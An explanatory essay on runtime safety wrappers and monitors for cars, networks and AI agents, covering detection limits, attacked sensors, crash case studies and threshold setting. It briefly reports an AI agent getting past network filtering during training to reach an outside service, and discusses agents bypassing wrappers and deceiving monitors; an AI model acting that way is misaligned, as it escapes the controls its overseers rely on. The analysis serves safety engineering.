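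Yang and colleagues compared guarded and unguarded robots in one simulated pouring task, which they designed to provoke mistakes. The complete guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent over 30 attempts. The simplest part of the guard, a filter with fixed limits on the arm's joints and their speed, reduced violations to 0.9 per attempt on its own. The researchers counted violations with an offline version of the compiled checks, so these figures exclude any hazard missing from the library.

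### An experiment that could settle the question

LabGuard isolates the quality of the translated rules, but it does not compare a good hand-written monitor with a good derived one at the same rate of false alarms. Researchers could do that with the simulated car and its brake monitor. They would build four monitors for the same driving network:

| | Lidar and speed only | Lidar, speed and camera |
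|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Braking-distance rule | Braking-distance rule plus a contrast check |
| Derived | Monitor trained on distance and speed | Monitor trained on all three inputs |

Each monitor would run with the threshold its designer chose. The researchers would then adjust all four on the same practice drives until each caused, say, one needless stop per 1,000 kilometres, and test them on new drives. Comparing the hand-written and derived rows at that rate would show whether the derived rule is better when both have the same information. Comparing the columns would show what the camera adds, and comparing each monitor before and after adjustment would show how much its performance depends on the threshold. All four would need the same brakes and conditions for returning control, because a gentler fallback could make its monitor look better.

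Researchers should score each monitor by the number of crashes, including those caused by needless stops. To distinguish 80 per cent coverage from 85 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 900 dangerous errors for each monitor. Replaying the same errors for all four monitors would reduce that number. Some drives should also include conditions that the rule's author did not anticipate and that are absent from the training data, such as a sensor fault that nobody had simulated. If a learned monitor wins only on familiar kinds of fog, the test shows that it fits its training data, but a designer would need much more evidence than that to replace a rule that works.

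## Failures that no wrapper can remove

Engineers can easily fix some of the failures described so far by improving the wrapper, without changing the sensors or the machine. If the wrapper lets the hot-water tank's valve open at 97 litres, they can correct the limit to 93. Raising a confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 may catch errors that the lower threshold missed.

Other failures would remain even if the designer made no mistakes. If a perfect designer could not prevent a harm with the same sensors, available actions, time to react and specification of what must not happen, that harm is irreducible relative to those four constraints. Relaxing one of them, for example by adding a sensor or lowering the speed, may still make the harm avoidable.

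| Failure | What makes it irreducible | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| A safe and a dangerous situation look the same | Sensors | A different sensor, more time to look, or an action that is safe in both |
| Watching one run cannot show or prevent a violation | What the monitor can observe and do | A stricter rule, comparison between runs, or a fallback that can do the missing task |
| Harm is unavoidable by the time the monitor can react | Time and available actions | Lower speed, earlier warning or a stronger fallback |
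| The wrapper's own intervention causes harm | Available fallbacks, and the information for choosing between them | A gentler fallback, or a person's confirmation before acting |
| Nobody listed the hazard or the route to it | Specification | Less access, lists of permitted actions, and investigation of incidents |

Real accidents often result from both these limits and ordinary design mistakes, so it takes some care to work out which part a better wrapper would have prevented.

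### Situations that look the same

Suppose a car's lidar picks up something low in the lane ahead, which could be an empty plastic bag or a lump of concrete. Keeping the same speed is safe only if it is a bag. If the two produce nearly the same readings, a wrapper that lets the car drive over bags will also let it hit concrete.

Wan and colleagues, whose separation theorem concerns replacing the component, also put numbers on this trade-off. They use three quantities:

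- ᾱ is the risk, in the dangerous situation, that the wrapper permits an unsafe action.
- β is the probability, in the safe situation, that the wrapper blocks the useful action, so 1 − β measures usefulness.
- δ is the total variation distance between the two situations' readings. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

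For any wrapper that decides from those readings,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof takes four steps:

1. When the object is a bag, the wrapper permits the car to keep its speed with probability at least 1 − β.
2. The wrapper's decision depends only on the readings, so replacing the bag with concrete can lower that probability by at most δ.
3. When the object is concrete, the wrapper therefore permits the car to keep its speed with probability at least 1 − β − δ.
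4. Keeping speed is unsafe in that case, so ᾱ is at least 1 − β − δ.

If β and δ are both 0.1, the risk is at least 0.8. To reduce it to 0.01 while still blocking only a tenth of harmless cases, the engineer would need readings different enough to make δ at least 0.89. The paper is a draft, but readers can easily check the proof, which applies equally to hand-written, computed and learned wrappers.

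The figure of 0.8 is the risk when the object really is concrete, not the overall accident rate. If only one such object in 10,000 is concrete, the wrapper would wrongly let the car continue for about one object in 12,500. The bound therefore matters most where the dangerous situation is fairly common or the harm is very large.

Looking for longer can help. For a sensor with a linear response and independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that

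δ ≤ (√T/2) × s

where T is the number of readings and s is the largest difference the two situations can make to one reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 0.2, one reading gives a δ of at most 0.1, and reaching 0.89 takes at least 80 readings. At ten readings a second, that is eight seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 120 metres. If s is zero, no number of readings will help.

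The bound still allows other ways to stay safe. The operator could keep the car on a closed road where concrete never appears. The car could slow down enough that it can still stop once it is close enough to identify the object, which is safe whether or not the object is concrete. It could also stop for every such object, but then β would equal 1. Adding a camera could make the readings easier to tell apart, which would relax the bound.

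For a chatbot, δ can be zero. A student and a poisoner may type the same question about a toxin, and the answer may be harmless to give to the student but dangerous to give to the poisoner. If a filter has only the text and answers 90 per cent of such students, it must also answer 90 per cent of such poisoners. A more intelligent filter cannot change this, but checking who is asking could, because it gives the filter new information.

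### Sensors that an attacker can influence

The problem gets worse when an attacker can choose some of the readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances load between cells and a fallback takes over before a cell becomes overloaded. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can buy. Authenticating the handsets is not enough, because a genuine handset can accurately report a condition that its owner created on purpose.

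Al-Eryani gives the condition under which the monitor can still do its job. Suppose the attacker controls q measurement channels and the measurements contain no noise. The monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a network that is well within its limits if, and essentially only if, engineers could delete any 2q channels and still work out the network's state from the rest. (The "only if" part assumes that the controller can reach the states the attack would hide.)

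If one of three thermometers in the same tank gives false readings, the other two still agree, so the monitor can ignore the false one. With only two thermometers, the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not which. Tolerating one false thermometer therefore takes two spare ones, which is why the number doubles.

The monitor only needs to determine whether the network is safe, not recover its whole state. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could tolerate one corrupted channel when it needed the full state, two when safety depended on a single cell, and three when safety depended on the total load. With three trusted counters inside base stations, which handsets cannot falsify, it could tolerate corruption in all six handset channels at once.

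These numbers come from a small linear model and are fragile. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from simulated data, an error of about 0.14 per cent changed the calculated tolerance from one channel to three. He presents the mechanisms, rather than the particular numbers, as his findings, which seems right.

If the condition fails, the monitor can still protect the network by checking every state that fits the readings and acting on the worst one. In one simulated attack, any load deviation above 1 was unsafe. A monitor that inferred the state the attacker wanted it to infer never triggered the fallback, and the largest deviation reached 52.9. The worst-case monitor triggered the fallback at step 13 and kept the largest deviation to 0.58. But an attacker who can push the load near the limit can trigger that monitor's fallback at will, so the network stays safe but becomes somewhat less useful.

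A monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises has no trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested one that scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. It worked when a single agent was wrong, cutting that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker deceived all the agents consistently, no agent's score fell below 0.48, while the load deviation reached 35.1.

Any check on documents that the invoice agent supplies could have the same weakness. A delivery record straight from the warehouse's scanner would be better evidence, provided the agent cannot edit it.

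### Rules that one run cannot settle

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only some kinds of rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. He proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if:

- the rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs;
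- every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. An example is "Never send a message after reading a file." To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

"The agent must eventually pay every approved invoice" is not a safety property. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the violation is never definite. With a 30-day deadline, the violation becomes definite once the deadline passes, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still cannot make it pay. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how long a user may wait for a shared resource, since a monitor can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. His conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient, as Basin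 and colleagues (2012) emphasise.

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can hold actions back until they form an acceptable sequence and then release them together, much as a database completes a transaction. For example, it could hold a log-in request until the user has obtained the right credentials.

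The brake monitor also inserts an action by braking when the driving network does not. A wrapper can therefore correct a component's failure to act if the wrapper can do the missing task itself. A wrapper could pay overdue invoices automatically, but it would first have to decide which were valid, and the company uses a learned agent because that decision is hard.

Even these more powerful monitors cannot enforce every rule. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. The program obeys the rule, but once it has started, it always has a file open. A monitor that held back the program's actions until every file was closed would hold them back forever. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email while the program waits for the reply, because nobody can reply until the email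 is sent.

Information leaks are harder to prevent because they depend on what would have happened in other runs. Suppose the invoice agent can read the payroll and sends a supplier the word "approved". The message reveals nothing about salaries if the agent would have sent it whatever they were, but if the agent sends it only when the finance director earns more than £100,000, it reveals that fact to anyone who knows the rule. The message is the same in both cases, so a monitor that watches only one run cannot distinguish between them.

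Engineers usually deal with this by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding all outside messages once the agent has read the payroll. The rule prevents leaks through messages but also blocks harmless messages. They could instead run a copy of the agent with altered salaries and see whether its message changes. Because a language model's output can vary at random, they would need many runs to tell a leak from ordinary variation. Removing the agent's access to the payroll is simpler and solves the problem.

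### States that are already unrecoverable

At 15 m/s, the brake monitor's threshold of 26.25 metres allows 7.5 metres for the half-second delay and 18.75 metres for braking. Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead. The monitor reacts at once, but the car has only 4.5 metres left when the brakes take effect, and it hits the child at about

√(15² − 2 × 6 × 4.5) = 13.1 m/s

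Even with no delay, the car would hit the child at 9 m/s. Below 18.75 metres, no monitor can avoid the collision by braking. Between 18.75 and 26.25 metres, a faster monitor or quicker brakes might avoid it, so a crash in that range may be a failure of the wrapper's design.

To stop within 12 metres, the car would have to slow at 25 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity, so stronger brakes would not be a practical answer. Steering might work if the next lane is empty and the wrapper can check that it is. Otherwise the car has to be going more slowly before the child appears. At 9.3 m/s (about 33 km/h), it could stop in time even with the half-second delay.

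A perfect designer could therefore add a rule that limits the car to 9.3 m/s beside parked cars. This would add about 40 seconds to each kilometre of such road. A wrapper can prevent the collision unless the operator insists on the higher speed or the hazard appears where nobody had reason to expect one.

Speed matters in the same way for vehicles already on the road. In Philadelphia, a partly automated Ford travelling at 72 mph hit stopped vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that at the posted limit of 45 mph, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Braking distance at 72 mph is about 2.6 times the distance at 45 mph.

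The fallback can also be too weak even when the monitor gives it plenty of time. In another of Al-Eryani's simulations, an attacker used real handsets to add genuine traffic to one cell. The fallback kept the network safe against two added sessions per period but not against five. In both cases, the monitor had accurate readings and switched at the right moment. Engineers sometimes overlook this limit because they treat every safe state as recoverable, which Al-Eryani calls a common error.

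A robotaxi collision in San Francisco shows how briefly a state may stay recoverable. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from investigators' reports. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph and hit her 0.78 seconds later. If the car had begun braking when she entered its lane, it would have missed her.

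The car's collision checker predicted the impact only 0.41 seconds beforehand, when the woman was about 3.5 metres away. To stop in that distance, the brakes would have had to act instantly and slow the car at roughly 10 m/s², which is about the most that road tyres can deliver. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact.

A perfect designer could probably have prevented this impact with the same sensors. The car had tracked the pedestrian into the next lane, and nearly five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for her and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision. It did not account for a possible collision between them and kept accelerating for much of the remaining time. A monitor that slowed the car when an accident was developing nearby would have had much more time to respond.

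### When the wrapper causes the harm

The robotaxi's fallback then made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. The car stopped with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it began an automatic manoeuvre to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Engineers designed this manoeuvre to reduce risk. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem selected whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on the location and apparent severity of the impact. The subsystem wrongly classified this frontal collision as a side impact and selected pulling over. The car stopped again only because its systems detected that a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

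A better wrapper would have prevented the dragging. Cruise updated the software on its supervised test cars and said the new version would have kept the car stationary. Koopman argues that the car had enough information to be cautious, because it had tracked a pedestrian and then lost her just before hitting something. He would have required at least a remote operator's permission before the car moved again. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

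Waiting for permission can also be dangerous, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. People had already criticised Cruise because its stranded cars obstructed traffic. Neither staying put nor pulling over is safe after every collision, and the sensors cannot always show which is safer. In this case, the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. Some risk of harm remains even when the wrapper makes the best choice its sensors and fallbacks allow.

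A wrapper can cause an accident even in a system with no learned component. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched sharply downwards at cruise, injuring more than 100 people. Its flight-control computers could automatically lower the nose to prevent a stall if the angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wings) became too large. A hand-written filter was supposed to stop false readings from triggering this protection. When the readings from one of three sensor units suddenly jumped, the filter used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

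A faulty unit produced repeated spikes. When one spike came 1.2 seconds after another, the filter let it through, and the computers pushed the nose down. Airbus later changed the filter, so a better wrapper removed this failure as well. But any protection strong enough to prevent a stall by pushing the nose down can also push it down when there is no stall.

The basic account of risk therefore needs another term:

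accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × (1 − coverage) + rate of interventions × probability that an intervention causes a new accident

In the earlier example, a wrapper that caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors left one accident per million hours. If the wrapper intervenes once every 100 hours, and one intervention in 10,000 causes a new accident, the interventions add one accident per million hours and double the total.

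Making the monitor more sensitive could then make the system less safe. Suppose a new threshold lets the wrapper catch 9,999 of every 10,000 errors but doubles the number of interventions. Missed errors now cause 0.1 accidents per million hours, but interventions cause 2.0. The total rises from 2.0 to 2.1, even though the wrapper misses a tenth as many errors. A gentler fallback would help more, because it would make each intervention less dangerous.

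### Hazards and routes that nobody listed

A wrapper can also enforce its specification perfectly and still fail because the specification omits something. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor can detect every way of sending a message. As he points out, some may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the rule covers email but not a shared folder, a program can copy the file to that folder without breaking the rule.

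The invoice agent's limits could have a similar gap. The allow-list checks that each payment goes to an approved supplier, but the agent may also have permission to change suppliers' bank details. It could then send money to the wrong account, and every payment would still pass the check. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past network filtering during training and reached an outside service.

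An otherwise sound safety guarantee can fail if the component has an unlisted route around the wrapper. Wan and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the component can act only through the wrapper. If it bypasses the wrapper with probability p, and a fraction r of its proposals are unsafe, the probability of harm is at least about p × r, however good the monitor is. A company cannot estimate p by measuring how well the wrapper handles the proposals it checks.

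A design can also leave out a kind of accident. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this sort of collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense that nothing had broken, but the design did not cover what happened. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

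Once somebody lists a hazard, a better wrapper can often handle it. LabGuard's library had no check for reactions that give off heat, for example, but its developers could write one. Cruise's engineers could write a rule for a pedestrian under the car after the accident showed the need for it. The failures that no wrapper can remove come from hazards nobody has listed yet, which nobody can count directly.

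Engineers can reduce this risk without guessing every hazard in advance. Lists of permitted actions and tighter access help because they also block routes to harm that nobody thought of. Investigating near misses as well as accidents can reveal gaps before they cause serious harm. These measures are easiest to apply to a narrow task such as paying invoices. A general-purpose assistant needs many more tools and permissions to be useful, and each one adds routes to harm that its designers may overlook.

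## Setting a wrapper's numbers without data

A rule that guards against a listed hazard still needs numbers. The brake monitor in the earlier examples assumes a half-second delay and brakes that deliver 6 m/s². Someone has to choose both values before the car has ever crashed, and in the wet-road example the car crashed because its brakes delivered less than 6 m/s².

A designer with no record of failures can calculate the worst case, compare how bad the two kinds of error would be, ask experts or try out values in simulation, but each method uses an assumption in place of the missing data.

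### Worst-case physics

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses the physics of braking to set the distances a driving wrapper enforces. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Nobody could drive while allowing for everything other road users might do, so RSS allows only for a reasonable worst case.

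When one car follows another, that worst case begins with the front car braking at b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond and may still be accelerating at a during the delay. It then brakes at b_min or harder. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

where v is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the delay, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The last term is the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the hand-written brake rule.

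With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the distance is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 m. If the engineer raises b_min to 6 m/s², the distance falls to 40.6 m. The table below starts from the 62.6 m case and changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Range | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ρ | 0.5 to 1.5 s | 43.2 to 83.4 m |
| Acceleration during the delay, a | 1 to 5 m/s² | 50.6 to 75.6 m |
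| Rear car's braking, b_min | 6 down to 3 m/s² | 40.6 to 84.7 m |
| Front car's braking, b_max | 6 to 10 m/s² | 54.3 to 67.6 m |

Over these ranges, the two numbers that matter most describe the designer's own car. Engineers can measure both on a test track, so they have little excuse for guessing them. The front car's braking ability is much harder to determine but makes less difference.

The designer must still set a limit on b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite value would require treating every car ahead as stationary, which would be unworkable in normal traffic. A low value keeps traffic moving but fails whenever a car brakes harder than assumed. They argue that regulators should settle the trade-off, because these numbers determine what every driver may assume about the others.

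*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind ModelPlex, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along a lane. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the numbers and assumptions fit real cars and roads.

### Fitting the numbers to traffic

The published values are often little more than starting points. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

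Some researchers choose a number to match a driving custom. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose b_min = 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour. With the paper's other values, the formula gives about 48 m at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50 m. The 6 m/s² is therefore not a measurement of brakes. The researchers used the resulting distance to identify dangerous moments in drone recordings of German motorways.

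*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked a safety-distance rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo's traffic recordings. Just over half of drivers kept the distance strictly, and almost 80 per cent scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for compliance. A wrapper that enforced the rule would therefore be more cautious than many of the drivers around it, but copying average behaviour instead would also copy the violations.

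Other studies adjust RSS itself. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tested the original and a modified version on 6,146 episodes from Shanghai, of which 223 were safety-critical. A follow-up, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), describes the original as overly conservative and changes the distance formula to shorten the gap without reducing safety. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits the parameters to driving in Los Angeles, using both safe and safety-critical episodes so it does not need many collisions. An Arizona project, described in IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, aims to find representative values from existing US recordings.

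Fitting the numbers to ordinary traffic avoids waiting for crashes, but it assumes that ordinary traffic shows the limits of what cars can do. Drivers seldom brake as hard as their cars allow. If the hardest braking in a set of recordings is 6 m/s² and the designer uses that as b_max, the required gap in the earlier example is 54.3 m. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 62.6 m.

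*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, estimates acceleration and braking limits from each vehicle's recent path instead of fixing them. This helps it adapt to rain or to an aggressive driver, but a few seconds of gentle driving contain little information about a car's emergency braking. It still uses some hand-set numbers, including a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways.

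### Brakes and roads that nobody can know exactly

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when engineers apply the formula to real brakes and roads. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Many things can change either car's braking figure. The car ahead may have better tyres or brakes than the manufacturer fitted. The car behind may have worn pads, overheated brakes or brakes wet from a puddle. The road surface may also differ between the two cars. In snow, the leader might brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

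The required gap depends heavily on how hard each car can brake. Koopman and colleagues calculated it for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the follower can brake at 0.6 to 1.0 g and the leader at 0.7 to 1.0 g, the gap must be 40.5 m. If the follower is on ice and the leader has excellent grip, it must be 727 m. A designer who always assumed the worst case would require the 727 m gap even on dry roads.

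Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover, and they add a separate calculation for it. The formula's derivation assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so that the cars are closest when both have stopped. Giving the rear car better brakes can break this assumption. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The formula then requires a distance of only 4.6 m. But the distance shrinks by 9.6 m before the cars' speeds match, so the rear car would hit the front one while both were still moving.

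Their remedy for variable conditions is to divide the car's operational domain into many small ones, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, each with its own limits on braking. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each, and the car switches between them as conditions change. It could switch early, for example by slowing before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if its sensors have detected no ice.

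Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like moving the uncertainty around. The proof now depends on whether the car has selected the right domain, and an unseen patch of ice could still put it in the wrong one. The change is still useful, because a designer can check whether a car correctly classifies a road as icy far more easily than they can check its exact braking limit. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of the switching to later work.

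### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

The engineering body IEEE has partly standardised the assumptions behind models like RSS. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a designer must assume that someone could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only consider what is reasonably foreseeable. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, considers only what is reasonably foreseeable. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, and describes ways to check that a model includes them.

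A designer must therefore choose a number for how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* offers ways to find values for a particular scenario and type of road. In the earlier example, one company could choose a b_max of 6 m/s², so its cars would keep a gap of 54 m, and another could choose 10 m/s², for a gap of 68 m.

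The standard makes such differences easier to find, because a regulator can ask each company for the same list of numbers. It does not provide the settled values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted from regulation.

### Thresholds from costs

Physics can set a distance but cannot determine how sure a monitor should be before it acts. Suppose a monitor estimates a probability p that harm will follow if the wrapper does nothing. Let C_miss be the cost of that harm and C_false the cost of a needless intervention. On average, waiting costs p × C_miss, and intervening costs (1 − p) × C_false. Intervening is cheaper when

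p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If a missed accident is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the wrapper should stop the system when the probability of an accident exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Designers have to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one accident, but they don't have to put a separate price on a life, because only the ratio matters. Changing the ratio from 1,000 to 100 raises the threshold to about 1 per cent.

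This version of the rule assumes that intervening always prevents the harm. If braking prevents only half of the accidents, the benefit halves and the threshold roughly doubles, to 0.2 per cent. The cost of a false alarm also has to include its later effects, such as pilots switching off a ground-avoidance system they no longer trust. Suppose one false alarm in 100 leads an operator to disable a wrapper that would later have prevented an accident. That adds 1,000/100 = 10 to the cost of each false alarm, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

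The weakest assumption is that p is accurate. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the wrapper has to distinguish a one-in-2,000 chance of harm from a one-in-500 chance, and a designer with no recorded failures cannot check estimates that small. The cost rule is still useful for exposing absurd settings. For example, waiting until harm is 90 per cent likely makes sense only if a needless intervention is nine times as bad as the accident.

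### Scoring the experts

Engineers who cannot measure a number can ask experts, but experts are often overconfident. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests them by asking each one the real question along with "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

For a driving wrapper, the real question might be how weakly a car's brakes could perform on a wet road. The seed questions could be about measured stopping distances for other cars and tyres. For every question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively.

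With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the high value. The calibration score is the probability of a result at least as far from this pattern if the expert's probabilities were right. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. One whose answers fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about one in a million, because 12 of the 20 true answers lie outside the stated ranges, when only about two should.

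A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to weight each expert's answers and usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

Analysts have used the method on nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Many individual experts were badly overconfident, and the weighted combinations usually did better than simple averages. The decision analyst Robert Clemen criticised early comparisons for testing the weights on the same seed questions that had produced them. When researchers later held back some seed questions for testing, the weighted combinations generally still did better, but by a smaller margin.

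The method assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the real question. This is plausible for brakes, where measurements of similar cars exist. There may be no similar questions with known answers for estimating the chance that a new language model will try to evade a payment limit, and the scores would then make the estimate look more rigorous than it is.

### Varying a number in simulation

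A simulator can show how much a number matters, even when it cannot establish the right value. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied how far ahead a monitor should look. Their simulated car had to pass through checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish before its fuel ran out. They gave it faulty commands, such as ones that could skip a checkpoint without causing a crash. The monitor simulated each command for a set number of steps and switched to a cautious fallback if it predicted a collision risk or a failed mission.

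| Steps ahead | Missions completed despite faults | Fallbacks per run | Acceptable commands rejected, in runs without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

With a short horizon, the monitor intervened about three times as often and completed fewer missions. Tsai and Hariri explain that it reacted too late, after the mission had become hard to save. Extending the horizon beyond four steps made almost no difference to mission success.

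They recommend four steps as the best practical compromise, but eight did at least as well in their own results, with as many missions completed and fewer acceptable commands rejected. Four is also close to the steep drop in performance, so a small difference between the simulator and a real road could matter more there. A designer with no field data should generally prefer a value in the middle of a range where performance barely changes.

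The last column needs more caution. The share of rejected commands rises to 11 per cent and then falls to 2 for no obvious reason. The mission success rates in those fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were very few runs.

Varying one number can also distract from a different weakness. In all 30 faulty missions that the car failed with the monitor in place, the fallback activated but could not rescue the mission, so improving the fallback would have helped more than choosing a better horizon.

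### Numbers for text filters

Designers of a language filter start with a written policy because they have no physical quantity, such as braking distance, from which to calculate a threshold. For example, a company that wants to protect its invoice agent from emails that try to redirect payments might have a policy of flagging any message that asks for money to go to an account not already on file.

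Developers can generate training examples from this policy, as Anthropic did with its constitution. The forbidden examples might include a blunt request, a polite one and one buried in a long thread. The examples should also include permitted messages that resemble forbidden ones, such as a supplier confirming its existing account number. If two people who read the policy label the same message differently, the company should clarify the policy before training anything.

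The classifier's output still needs a threshold, but the cost rule cannot be applied to that output directly because synthetic training sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does. Suppose that half the training examples are harmful but only one real message in 10,000 is. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that a training example is harmful, but only 99 to 9,999 for a real message, a probability of about 1 per cent.

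If a missed fraud is 1,000 times as bad as a needless flag, the company should intervene when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91. If only one message in a million is harmful, the score threshold should be 0.999. The threshold therefore depends on a guess about how common attacks are, which perhaps nobody knows to within a factor of 100 before deployment.

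Developers can avoid the guess by fixing the rate of false alarms instead, as Anthropic's researchers did, because harmless text is plentiful. This keeps false alarms tolerable but does not control how many attacks the filter catches. To learn anything about that, developers need attacks that were not in the training data. They could hold out one whole type of synthetic attack, such as messages in another language, and test the classifier on it, though the result would still cover only attacks that somebody thought of.

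### One second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had set a one-second delay before the vehicle could brake in an emergency. According to the NTSB, Uber said it had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

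Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During the one-second delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the human operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake up to those same limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

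These numbers worked badly together because an emergency was, by definition, already too severe for the car's permitted braking, and a second's delay would normally make it worse. The car could therefore brake to its limits only if the hazard had moved or turned out to be less serious than it first appeared.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 mph. The delay took up the next second, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

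The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what each number contributed. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

| Braking from the moment the car recognised the emergency | Estimated speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened, with the one-second delay | 39 mph |
| No delay, with both of Uber's braking limits | 35 mph |
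| No delay, with only the 7 m/s² limit | 18 mph |
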